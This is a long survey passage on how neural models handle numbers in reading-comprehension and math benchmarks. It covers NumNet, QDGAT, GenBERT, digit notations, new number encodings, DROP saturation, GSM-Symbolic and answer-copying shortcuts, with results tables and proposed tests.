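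Take the field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards, and shrink each vector to a single entry, 1. Suppose that every relevance weight is 1, and that the matrix multiplies a message by −1 if the sender is greater and by +1 if it isn't. With W_f = 1 and b_f = 0, one round gives:

| Number | Messages received | Average | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 33 | −1, +1, +1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
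| 24 | −1, −1, +1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 21 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |

The new entries rank the kicks by length, and a sign head could learn to assign the plus sign to the highest-ranked one. If the 33 became 58, the two links between it and the 53 would swap labels, and the top two entries would also swap. Multiplying every number by 100 would not change the graph. In the full passage, the network would still have to use the words to tell field goals from touchdowns.

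To check whether the order itself helped, Ran and colleagues also trained a version in which links joined all the numbers but carried no labels. They used their rewritten comparison questions. The table gives F1:

| Model | Comparison questions | Numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet+, no graph | 75.6 | 66.9 |
| Graph without labels | 75.9 | 67.8 |
| NumNet | 80.4 | 69.8 |

Message passing alone added almost nothing on comparison questions, but the labels added 4.5 points. The two graphs differ only in whether they contain the order of the numbers, so this is good evidence that NumNet used that order on some questions. Removing either label alone made no real difference on these questions, which makes sense because the absence of a "greater" link conveys the same information as a "not greater" link.

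NumNet also correctly answered both examples that NAQANet+ got wrong. It chose the 18-to-24 age group as the larger one and computed 26 − 22 for Longwell's two longest field goals.

On numerical answers, the order added only 2 points, whereas letting the sign head use the constant 100 added about 14. By a rough calculation, the order could not have added much more. The development set has 475 superlative questions with numerical answers, and the original NAQANet scored 69.2 F1 on them. Correcting all its errors on those questions would have raised the score on all 5,842 numerical answers by only 2.5 points.

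NumNet's graph contains only numbers that appear in the text. One passage lists a county's population in age bands, and the question is whether more people were 40 and older or 19 and younger. The bands add up to 51.5% for the older group and 19.5% for the younger, but neither total has a node in the graph, and NumNet answered "19 and younger". In a sample that Ran and colleagues checked, NumNet got about 76% of sorting and comparison questions right. Questions that depend on a derived number like these totals made up 19% of its errors. The graph's links also don't record how far apart two numbers are, so they can't show that 1963–1974 is a longer period than 1979–1989.

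NumNet gives the network the order of the numbers by size, but its training doesn't force the network to use that order when the words are enough to find the answer. NumNet also keeps the ordinary encoding of each numeral alongside its graph, which may be why it did so badly when Kim and colleagues multiplied numbers by 100. The low scores of NumNet+ without the passage don't show whether it uses the order.

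The graph would make a direct test easy. A tester could swap the labels on the two links between 33 and 53, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the plus sign moves to the 33. Ran and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Linking numbers by type instead

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020) made the next improvement to this design in *Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text*. Their model, QDGAT, links numbers of the same type, using eight types that include percentages, dates, money and yards. It also links each number to the people, places and other entities in the same sentence, and it uses the question to decide which links matter. QDGAT leaves out the "greater" links that show the order of numbers, because early experiments with them "did not improve results".

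With the RoBERTa encoder, QDGAT scored 85.9 F1 on the development set and NumNet+ scored 84.4. On numerical answers, QDGAT scored 86.2 and NumNet+ scored 83.1. When Chen and colleagues removed the types and entities from QDGAT, its overall score fell to 84.9.

One of the paper's examples shows what the types contribute. In a Swiss town, 13.0% of people are between 10 and 19 years old, and 14.3% are between 20 and 29. Asked for the difference in percentage between teenagers and adults, NumNet+ computed 19 − 13.0 − 10, which mixes ages with percentages. QDGAT computed 14.3 − 13.0 = 1.3.

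Chen and colleagues give no figures for the early experiments, so the reason the order didn't help is unclear. RoBERTa may already have supplied it, whereas Ran and colleagues ran their ablation on a network without a pretrained language model. Or DROP may have too few questions that need it. Either way, a rule can use the numbers' types while ignoring their values, so QDGAT's lead over NumNet+ is not evidence of better numeracy. Retraining QDGAT with each number replaced by a placeholder that gives only its type, such as "percentage 1" or "percentage 2", would show how much of its score depends on values.

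### Making the network write the answer

*Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* (Geva, Gupta and Berant, 2020) introduces GenBERT, a model with no sign head or count head. GenBERT can either copy a span or write an answer one digit at a time with a decoder, a part of the network that produces text. When it uses the decoder, it has to do the arithmetic itself.

DROP alone was not enough to teach this. A version of GenBERT that started from BERT and trained only on DROP scored 49.3 F1, about 20 points below earlier models. Geva and colleagues therefore generated two sets of practice data:

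- **Numerical data:** a million expressions with almost no text, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 or "largest(13.42, 115.5, 72.76)". Others ask for the days between two dates, or for the percentage outside a group.
- **Textual data:** 2.5 million questions about passages made from twelve sentence templates. Software keeps track of who has how many of what and works out the answer. In one passage, a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families and a commander recruits 1,949 Polish ones, so there are 47 more Japanese families.

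The model practised on these before it trained on DROP. It also kept predicting hidden words in ordinary text, so that it wouldn't lose its command of language. The table shows F1 on the development set, with the smaller version of MTMSN for comparison:

| Model | All questions | Numerical answers | Single-span answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT, no practice data | 49.3 | 42.3 | 67.3 |
| With numerical data | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
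| With textual data | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| With both | 72.3 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| MTMSN | 72.8 | 75.0 | 71.3 |

GenBERT matched MTMSN on numerical answers while doing its own arithmetic. Its lead on questions answered with a span of text may also come from calculating internally. To answer "Who threw 45 total yards for touchdowns?", a model must add up yards before it can find the name, so a calculator at the end of the network runs too late to help.

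The new design forces the network to use the numbers' values, but mainly in the calculation. GenBERT can still choose the numbers and the operation from the wording, and it can subtract column by column without representing how large either number is. But no rule about wording can answer the "largest" expressions, because their numbers are random. The researchers also split the whole numbers from 0 to 20,000 into separate sets for training and checking, and GenBERT got more than 96% of the check examples right. It must therefore have learned to compare numbers within that range rather than memorising them.

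It is doubtful that GenBERT learned anything more general. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) notes that the textual data closely resemble DROP. They cover the same two subjects, American football and history, with similar vocabulary, the same operations and numbers of similar length. Geva and colleagues also tested GenBERT on school word problems, but their sentence templates came from the same collection as one of the test sets. GenBERT solved 22.8% of that set, compared with 32.2% for MTMSN. No model they tested could handle calculations with more than three terms.

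Putting GenBERT's trained encoder into two existing DROP models that use a calculator raised exact match by about 2 points in each, from 63.0 to 65.1 and from 67.3 to 69.3. The same practice with numbers had raised GenBERT's own exact match by almost 23 points. The practice therefore helped a network that has to calculate far more than it helped one that only picks signs for a calculator.

Raising the 33-yard field goal to 58 yards would test GenBERT's choice of number, as it would for a sign head. For sums and differences, a tester should also separate correct calculations with the wrong numbers from incorrect calculations with the right ones, because only the first kind of error shows a failure to choose the right numbers.

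### Labelling the place of each digit

GenBERT's score fell from 72.3 to 45.1 F1 when Kim and colleagues multiplied numbers in the DROP passages by 100. They tried to reduce this decline with E-digit notation, which adds the letter "e" and a power of ten after each digit. For example, 2015 becomes "2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0", where "2 e 3" means 2 × 10³.

Kim and colleagues trained GenBERT on DROP in this notation and in three older ones, without enlarging the training numbers. They then tested each version on numbers multiplied by 100:

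| Notation | How it writes 2015 | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT's own | 2015, which the model splits into digits | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Digits | 2 0 1 5 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Digits with powers of ten | 2 10e3 0 10e2 1 10e1 5 10e0 | 43.0 | 49.9 |
| Digits with place values | 2 1000 0 100 1 10 5 1 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| E-digit | 2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0 | 57.9 | 64.0 |

On the original numbers, GenBERT scored slightly lower with E-digit (71.1 F1) than without it (72.3). Multiplying the numbers by 100 therefore lowered F1 by 7 points with E-digit and by 27 without it. GenBERT already split numbers into digits, so most of the benefit must come from the place labels.

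Exact match is a safer score than F1 here. DROP's F1 rule gives a wrong number a score of zero, so the two scores should be almost equal on numerical answers. But in Kim and colleagues' test with 100 added to the numbers, E-digit scored 62.4 exact match and 75.0 F1 on those answers. The F1 program may have split "2 e 3 0 e 2" into six words and given partial credit for some of them. Exact match in that test was between 62.0 and 62.6 for all five notations, perhaps because errors in the answer key limited them all to about the same score. With numbers multiplied by 100, the gain in exact match on numerical answers is still large, from 39.1 to 61.6.

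E-digit makes a number's approximate size easy to find. The first place label gives the number of digits. A model can compare two whole numbers by that label and then by their digits from left to right. The training numbers stayed the same, so the notation does more than widen the range of familiar numbers. But a model that picks the first field goal mentioned could also benefit from a notation that makes 5,300 more familiar. Raising the 33 to 58 and then multiplying every number by 100 would show whether the model compares numbers it has rarely seen.

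Kim and colleagues used only GenBERT because the other models can't write answers in a new notation. A sign head wouldn't need to, because it could receive the passage in E-digit form while the calculator used the ordinary values. Any gain would then come from better choices of sign rather than better arithmetic.

### Training on altered passages

Wallace and colleagues left NAQANet as it was and changed its training data. For each comparative and superlative training question, they added one copy with larger numbers in the passage. They multiplied all the numbers by a random whole number from 1 to 10 and then added another from 0 to 20. For the test, they enlarged the numbers further, with multipliers from 11 to 20 and additions from 21 to 40. The table gives F1:

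| Questions | Original numbers, usual training | Original numbers, with altered copies | Larger numbers, usual training | Larger numbers, with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | 67.7 | 70.9 | 32.2 | 62.4 |
| Comparative | 76.4 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 76.8 |
| All | 49.2 | 49.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

Adding just one extra copy per question almost doubled the score on superlative questions with larger numbers. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation, and the number ranges support this. In the test, a 21-yard field goal becomes a distance between 252 and 460 yards. In the altered training passages, a 53-yard field goal can become anything up to 550 yards, so many of the "larger" test numbers were within the range the model had seen in training.

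Performance on comparative questions had little room to improve, because it dropped only 3.4 points on larger numbers under the usual training. One would expect such a small drop if NAQANet answers most either-or questions without using the passage.

Training with the altered copies also helped on questions that were neither comparative nor superlative, although Wallace and colleagues made no copies of those questions. The table's figures imply that larger numbers lowered scores on them by about 5.2 points after the usual training and about 3.2 points after training with the copies. Some of the improvement must therefore come from familiarity with larger numerals rather than from better comparison.

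The altered copies also keep the numbers in order, so a rule such as "pick the first field goal" is rewarded as much on a copy as on the original. To make the model use order, the training data need pairs of passages with the same words but different right answers. For example, the football passage could appear once with a 33-yard field goal and once with a 58-yard one in its place, making the answers 53 and 58. A rule that ignores the numbers' values is wrong on at least one passage in every such pair, so training penalizes it.

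Software can't easily make these pairs from DROP, which doesn't record which numbers in a passage refer to field goals. A generator like the one Geva and colleagues wrote could make them, because it keeps track of what every number refers to. A model trained on such pairs might still compare only familiar numbers correctly, so the test should include numbers well outside the training range.

The reversed either-or questions in NAQANet+'s training data apply the same idea to position, because a model that always chooses the first option gets one version of each question wrong. But reversing the options doesn't change the numbers, so a tester would have to swap the two groups' figures in the passage to find out whether the model relies on general knowledge instead.

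### Newer ways to encode numbers

Some work from 2025 and 2026 continues along the lines of E-digit. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) proposes adding a suffix to each of the three-digit groups into which many language models split numbers. Without a suffix, the group "123" might stand for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000, and the model has to infer which from its position. Commas separate the groups but don't indicate their scale.

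The same paper describes Number Token Loss, which changes the training signal instead. Ordinary training treats every wrong numeral as equally wrong. For example, when the right answer is 3, NAQANet's count head is penalised in the same way for 4 as for 9. Number Token Loss penalises numbers more the further they are from the right one, so it penalises 9 more than 4. This rewards a model for getting close to the right number, but doesn't penalise it for choosing the right number for the wrong reason.

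Other researchers compute a number's vector directly from its value. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, compare three such methods:

- **xVal** multiplies one learned vector by the number. The numbers must first fit between −5 and 5, because later layers rescale large vectors. If a million maps to 5, then 53 and 54 are only 0.000005 apart.
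- **FoNE** represents a number by waves of different lengths, much like the circles that researchers have found inside language models. Adding two numbers then needs only a simple operation on matching entries, with no carrying. Multiplication has no comparable shortcut.
- **BitTokens**, their own method, uses the binary format in which computers store decimals. It consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand. For example, 53 is 1.65625 × 2⁵ and 24 is 1.5 × 2⁴. The larger of two positive numbers has the larger exponent or, if the exponents are equal, the larger significand.

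With the BitTokens number encoding, even small language models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. The aim was efficiency, since nearly all of the eight leading models Kreitner and colleagues tested could already sort numbers and find the largest without error, but needed thousands of tokens of written reasoning for hard calculations. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a better encoding changes which numbers a model picks from a passage.

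Probes recover numbers well from ordinary vectors, so a model may not need a new encoding to have information about size. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* covers numbers that have their own vector, such as 42, so a new encoding has more to offer for long numbers that a model would otherwise split up. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that even models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how they function.

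The choice also depends on whether the model has already been trained. Ni notes that changing how a model splits or encodes numbers usually requires training from scratch. Practical options for a trained model include further training on varied numerical examples, though the gains carry over only weakly to other notations. Yuchi and colleagues gained another 3 points on comparisons by adding a probe's loss during such training.

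A new encoding can either replace the numeral or accompany it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses one encoder in both ways:

num(x) = W φ(x) + MLP(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + e_sign(x)

Here φ(x) is a set of waves whose wavelengths are powers of ten, the logarithm gives the number's approximate size, and the last term gives its sign. When this vector replaces the numeral, the model cannot rely on spelling, for instance by treating anything that starts with "19" as a year. A model that receives both the numeral and the vector can ignore the vector.

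Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, chose to add rather than replace. They put a special marker in front of each number and compute the marker's vector, f(x), from the number's value. The digits follow as usual, so the method works with existing ways of splitting text. When the model writes a number itself, the value isn't available yet, and the network has to predict the marker's vector from its current internal state. Training therefore combines three losses:

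total loss = loss with the true vector + loss with the predicted vector + λ × (1 − similarity of the two vectors)

The weight λ sets how much the match between the vectors counts. The second loss requires an extra pass through the network, which doubles the computation needed for training. Without it, the model could learn to depend on a value that it won't have when it writes an answer. Dutulescu and colleagues report better results than their baselines on arithmetic tasks across several notations and lengths, with input numbers of up to seven digits. These tasks are purely numerical, so the model doesn't have to find the right numbers in a passage.

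The separate marker also allows a test that would be hard to run on an ordinary model. In the passage with the four field goals, a tester could keep the digits "33" but give the marker for that number the vector for 58. If the model then names the 33-yard kick as the longest, its choice depends on the encoded size. If it still answers 53, its answer depends on the digits or the words.

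## The same question for language models that write out their answers

A language model writes its answer as text instead of using a sign head or count head. It can write out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. If the question is how many years lay between the two Super Bowls, the model might write "2003 − 1997 = 6", or send "2003 − 1997" to a calculator and copy the result. Either way, it has to pick two numbers from the passage and put them in the right order, and the words around the numbers can still be enough for it to do that.

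### Leaving the arithmetic to software

A model that calls a calculator divides the work as NAQANet did. This design is usually sound for someone who only needs correct answers, because software subtracts correctly however long the numbers are. The model can answer how many more people than households a town has without determining which number is larger.

The calculator can hide a failure when the model has to compare numbers before calling it. Ryan Longwell's field goals of 26, 22 and 19 yards are an example. To find how much longer his longest was than his second longest, a language model could write any of these:

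| What the model writes | Result | Where the comparison happens |
|---|---|---|
| `26 - 22` | 4 | In the model, if anywhere |
| `26 - 19` | 7 | In the model, if anywhere |
| `k = sorted([26, 22, 19]); k[-1] - k[-2]` | 4 | In the software |

The calculator correctly computes 26 − 19 as 7, so the user can't tell from the result that the model chose the wrong kick. The short Python program in the last row avoids this risk by sorting the kicks from shortest to longest and subtracting the second-last from the last. If the 22-yard kick had been 41 yards, the same program would still give the right answer, 15.

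A user should prefer the program, but its answer isn't evidence of the model's numeracy, because the model only listed the three kicks. To test the model, a tester would ask for a plain expression, forbid functions such as `sorted` and `max`, and then change which kick is second longest.

The model still has to pass the right values to the program. Ni writes that using a tool "relocates" the need to represent numbers correctly rather than removing it. The model must turn "12 million" into 12000000, leave out the touchdowns, and give Python numbers rather than text. Python's `max(["9", "53"])` returns "9", because it compares text character by character and 9 comes after 5. Ni recommends checking the model's equation before trusting the result, which is easier than with older span-copying models because the expression is written out.

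### Ni's test of representing and calculating

Ni's distinction between representing a number and carrying out a procedure on it predicts that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. To test this, Ni gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, three leading models of early 2026, a set of short numerical tasks called Number Cookbook. Gemini 3 ran once with minimal reasoning and once with extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, for numbers of ordinary length and for longer ones:

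| Model | Ordinary length | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

All four did better on the tasks Ni classes as representation than on the procedure tasks, by about 19 percentage points on average for ordinary numbers and 27 for longer ones. Ni takes this as evidence that the two abilities are separate. The gap alone is weak evidence, because the representation tasks may be easier. The representation tasks also include counting a number's digits, which a model can do without representing how large the number is.

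On longer numbers, extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's score by about 29 points on procedures and 9 on representation. That fits Ni's explanation that written steps help a model keep track of carries and columns but can't change how it takes in the numerals. With extended reasoning, the model used 6,247 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question instead of 293.

The ranking changed when the numbers were part of a longer text. On a sample from NumericBench, a test of numerical skill, GPT-5.4 scored highest on arithmetic in context, with 84.8%, although it had done worst on the isolated tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.2% and Gemini 3 about 77% with either setting. Ni suggests that a model also needs the ability to identify which quantities in a text are relevant. NAQANet's sign head does this by assigning zero to most of the numbers in a passage. If the results hold up, a model's score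 on arithmetic without context is a poor guide to how well it will choose numbers from a football report.

### Whether DROP still separates models

The newest DROP scores barely distinguish models that differ greatly in size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results for three base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. Each saw one worked example:

| Model | Total parameters | DROP F1 | SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) |
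|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | 671 billion | 88.2 | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 88.6 | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 1.6 trillion | 88.7 | 55.2% |

The DROP scores are within half a point of each other, and DeepSeek treats differences of up to 0.3 points as ties. The largest model scored almost twice as high as the other two on the factual questions.

OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public set of test programs and results that the company stopped updating in July 2025, lists DROP scores for many of its models and some by other developers. A footnote calls DROP "saturated" for OpenAI's newer models, meaning that scores have stopped rising in a useful way. The table compares some of these scores with results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

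| Model | DROP F1 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | 90.2 | 96.4% |
| o3, high reasoning effort (2025) | 89.8 | 98.1% |
| o3, default effort (2025) | 80.6 | 97.8% |
| o3, low effort (2025) | 82.3 | 96.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 79.4 | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (2025) | 82.2 | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 84.8 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters (2024) | 79.6 | 68.0% |
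| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 59.5 | 51.9% |

DROP still separates the smallest Llama model from the other two, but among stronger models its ranking is a poor measure of numerical skill. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of its family, scores higher than GPT-4.1 on DROP but 20 points lower on MATH. o3 gains 9 points on DROP between default and high effort, while its MATH score hardly changes. Differences in how the models phrase their answers could produce these results, since DROP's scoring has been sensitive to details as small as a line break or a full stop.

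Wrong reference answers may also hold scores down. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found five in their sample of 52 subtraction questions. If that error rate held for the whole dataset, a perfect model would score about 90. The overall rate is probably lower, since Dua and colleagues scored 96.4 F1 when they answered test questions themselves.

Wrong labels don't explain every remaining error, though. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen benchmarks that were considered saturated, to remove mistakes and ambiguous questions. Models still failed on some of the corrected questions.

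No DROP scores seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. A high score would add little to what is known about numeracy, because DROP scores don't show whether a model relied on the wording or on the size of the numbers.

### School problems with new numbers

Researchers who study today's models more often use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math problems, and its variants. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built one variant, GSM-Symbolic, to check whether models had memorised the original problems. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 of the problems with blanks, then filled in each problem in 50 ways. The 25 models they tested did worse on the 5,000 new problems than on the 100 originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

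Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of those models, all with downloadable weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. They point out that the 50 versions of a problem aren't independent pieces of evidence, because some problems are harder than others in every version. So they fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

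log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + β × V

V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a wrong one. A negative β means new versions are harder than the originals. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant difference.

The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of how large the numbers in a problem are:

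γ = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + …

For Longwell's kicks, γ is about 4.0. Multiplying all three numbers by 100 adds 2 to γ for each number, raising it to about 10.0. Four of the eight significant differences disappeared when γ was included in the statistical model.

Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a Python function instead of calculating in prose. Larger numbers no longer significantly lowered their scores. For phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model from 2023, the difference between original and new problems also disappeared, so it had probably been choosing reasonable steps but getting the arithmetic wrong. By contrast, Google's gemma-2-9b, from 2024, did significantly worse on new versions only with the original style of prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues suspect that it was reproducing patterns from its training data.

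These results weaken the general conclusion of 2024, but they don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because with only 100 templates a drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. A calculator may not always solve the problem of large numbers. Długosz and colleagues cite a study of GSM8K problems with a much wider range of numbers, in which larger values often disrupted the reasoning steps themselves. NAQANet similarly lost accuracy on enlarged numbers even though its calculator kept using the original ones.

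GSM-Symbolic provides little evidence about whether a model compares numbers by size. In most school problems, like the one about Jack's pens, the story determines the calculation, so a model could pass even if it received placeholders instead of numbers. A fall in accuracy on the new versions therefore suggests memorisation or poor arithmetic more than poor comparison.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with an irrelevant clause. Ni reports that this lowered some models' scores by up to 65%. The added clause tests whether a model leaves out the irrelevant numbers. That is closer to the sign head's task, though a reader can usually tell from the words alone that a number is irrelevant.

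Ni also tested the three leading models of early 2026 on GSM-Symbolic. "Added clause" is a variant with an extra clause in each problem:

| Model | Main version | Added clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 26.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 78.2% | 56.3% |

Only the GPT-5.4 row looks like a plausible measure of skill. The extra clause should make the problems harder, yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 10 points higher with it. Gemini 3's score of 26.4% is even stranger, because Ni writes that leading models exceed 95% on GSM8K, and a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve about two thirds of it. Ni gives neither the number of problems used nor the rule for finding the answer in the model's text. A scoring program that missed answers in an unexpected format could produce figures like these,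 as happened with DROP on Hugging Face's ranking. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that new numbers alone no longer make problems much harder for the best models.

### Copying the number before the answer marker

Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model uses them. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examined the point where a model turns its written solution into a final answer. The experiments used three small models from 2024 and the first 500 GSM8K test problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 67.0% of the problems, Llama-3.2-1B 45.6% and Gemma-2-2B 66.2%.

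The main experiment had four steps:

1. Keep the problems that the model solved, along with its written solutions.
2. Change some of the numbers in each solution.
3. Give the changed solution back to the model as though it had just written it, followed by "####", the marker that comes before the answer in GSM8K.
4. Record the number that the model writes next.

The table shows how often that number was the right answer. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

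| Solution given back to the model | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Final answer right, other numbers wrong | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Other numbers right, final answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Other numbers right, text cut off before the final answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
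| No written solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Making the steps nonsensical had almost no effect as long as the right answer was still in the text. When only the answer was wrong, the correct steps before it hardly helped. Yet Qwen could finish the calculation from those steps about 40% of the time if the text stopped before any final answer, so the wrong answer kept it from doing arithmetic it could otherwise do. Gemma's figures are lower throughout because it performs poorly when text is given back to it, even its own unchanged solution.

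Liu next left the right answer in place and added a wrong one after it. Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. They copied a number that was off by one slightly more often than a random number of the same length. Gemma copied the wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where the procedure worked properly for it.

Position wasn't the only thing that mattered. The words around the added number had a large effect on how often the two less selective models copied it:

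| How the wrong number appears at the end | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is" and the number | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| A correction saying that it "should be" the number | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note:" and the number | 20.6% | 33.9% |

This is close to what a sign head can do with "sold" and "estimate" in the painting question. The model picks a number by its position and the words next to it, whatever its value. When the added number was a result from an earlier step of the same solution, Qwen copied it 86% of the time and Llama 25%.

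Two larger models copied the wrong number much less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Both still relied heavily on finding the right answer in the text, but they rejected most of the wrong ones. Liu calls these results preliminary because they come from only two models. Training a small model to reason at length seems to help a little. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 2025 model trained this way, copied the wrong number 70.6% of the time.

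Copying isn't a fault in itself, because a model that has worked out an answer and written it down should repeat it after the marker. Liu also reports that when the models wrote freely, their final answers matched the last number in their solutions 96% to 97% of the time, and 90% to 96% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the tampering experiments, because a model that made a mistake in its last calculation and then repeated the result would show the same pattern. Liu makes no claim about how the models calculate while writing the steps.

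Suppose a small model writes out the four field goals in the football passage, writes that 53 is the longest, and gives 53 as its answer. The last step may only copy that number. If so, any comparison of sizes happened earlier, when the model first wrote that 53 was the longest. To judge numeracy, a tester should change the passage and let the model write a new solution, because changing the written solution tests only the copying.

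### Shortcuts that use the size of numbers

"Shortcut" can also mean a quick and useful method of calculation. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts of this kind. For example, since 98 is close to 100, one can calculate 98 × 14 as 100 × 14 − 2 × 14 = 1,372. One can also tell that 11/12 is larger than 10/11 because it is only 1/12 short of 1, while 10/11 is 1/11 short.

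Such a method is almost the reverse of the shortcuts that a sign head can learn. It is valid mathematics, and a solver has to look at the values to know when to use it. If 98 becomes 73, the wording of the problem stays the same but the trick no longer saves any work. A rule that subtracts the figure near "estimate" from the figure near "sold" applies whatever the values are. Confusing the two kinds of shortcut can lead to the wrong conclusion, because a model that uses calculation shortcuts well shows some grasp of number size.

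Some tricks in SenseMath don't depend on size. One item asks for 70 × 16 and offers 1123, 1119, 1121 and 1120. Any multiple of 70 ends in 0, so the final digit is enough to identify 1120 as the answer.

SenseMath has 4,800 multiple-choice questions, in matched versions with the same wording. A shortcut works well in one version, helps a little in another and doesn't help in the third, which is the control. Zhuang and colleagues tested five small models from 2024 or 2025. These were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-30B, with about 30 billion, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, whose sizes OpenAI doesn't publish. On four-digit questions with a good shortcut, the models used one in 20% to 39% of their answers when asked to reason step by step. When the prompt told them to rely on number sense and easy calculations, this rose to 68% to 86%.

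The models were poor at identifying when a shortcut would help. GPT-4o-mini labeled every question as one where a shortcut would help, so it was right on all the questions with a good shortcut and wrong on all the controls. Qwen3-8B's results were almost identical. Llama-3.1-8B did best on the controls but got only 21% of them right.

Zhuang and colleagues also report that the number-sense prompt improved the accuracy of the more capable models, by as much as 15 points for GPT-4.1-mini on eight-digit numbers. But averaged over all lengths, that model gained about 9 points both on questions with a good shortcut and on the controls, which have no shortcut to explain the gain. Another possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per answer. Long multiplication written out digit by digit may run past that limit, and a prompt that asks for brief reasoning would then help with any question.

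So SenseMath gives better evidence about whether models recognise useful features of numbers than about how much accuracy they gain from them. It also shows how to make a test fair by using the same wording in matched questions. If a model then judges the good-shortcut questions and the controls differently, it must be responding to the numbers.

### Right once and right every time

AI can do more than the failures of small models suggest. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam* that AI has contributed to computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, both famous open mathematical questions. A model that can do this can certainly tell that 53 is more than 33, but it remains uncertain whether such models do easy things correctly every time.

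Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to succeed consistently across a group of variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. The weakest model's rate of getting at least one answer in a group right was 80 points higher than its rate of getting them all right.

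Some of the questions are numerical, but the published examples have little to do with the size of written numbers. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam mostly tests counting what is in a picture rather than comparing numerals.

The gap between the two scores is also roughly what occasional random mistakes would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. For 96% and 98%, the figures are about 85% and 92%. The best models' consistent scores are roughly in line with these figures, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

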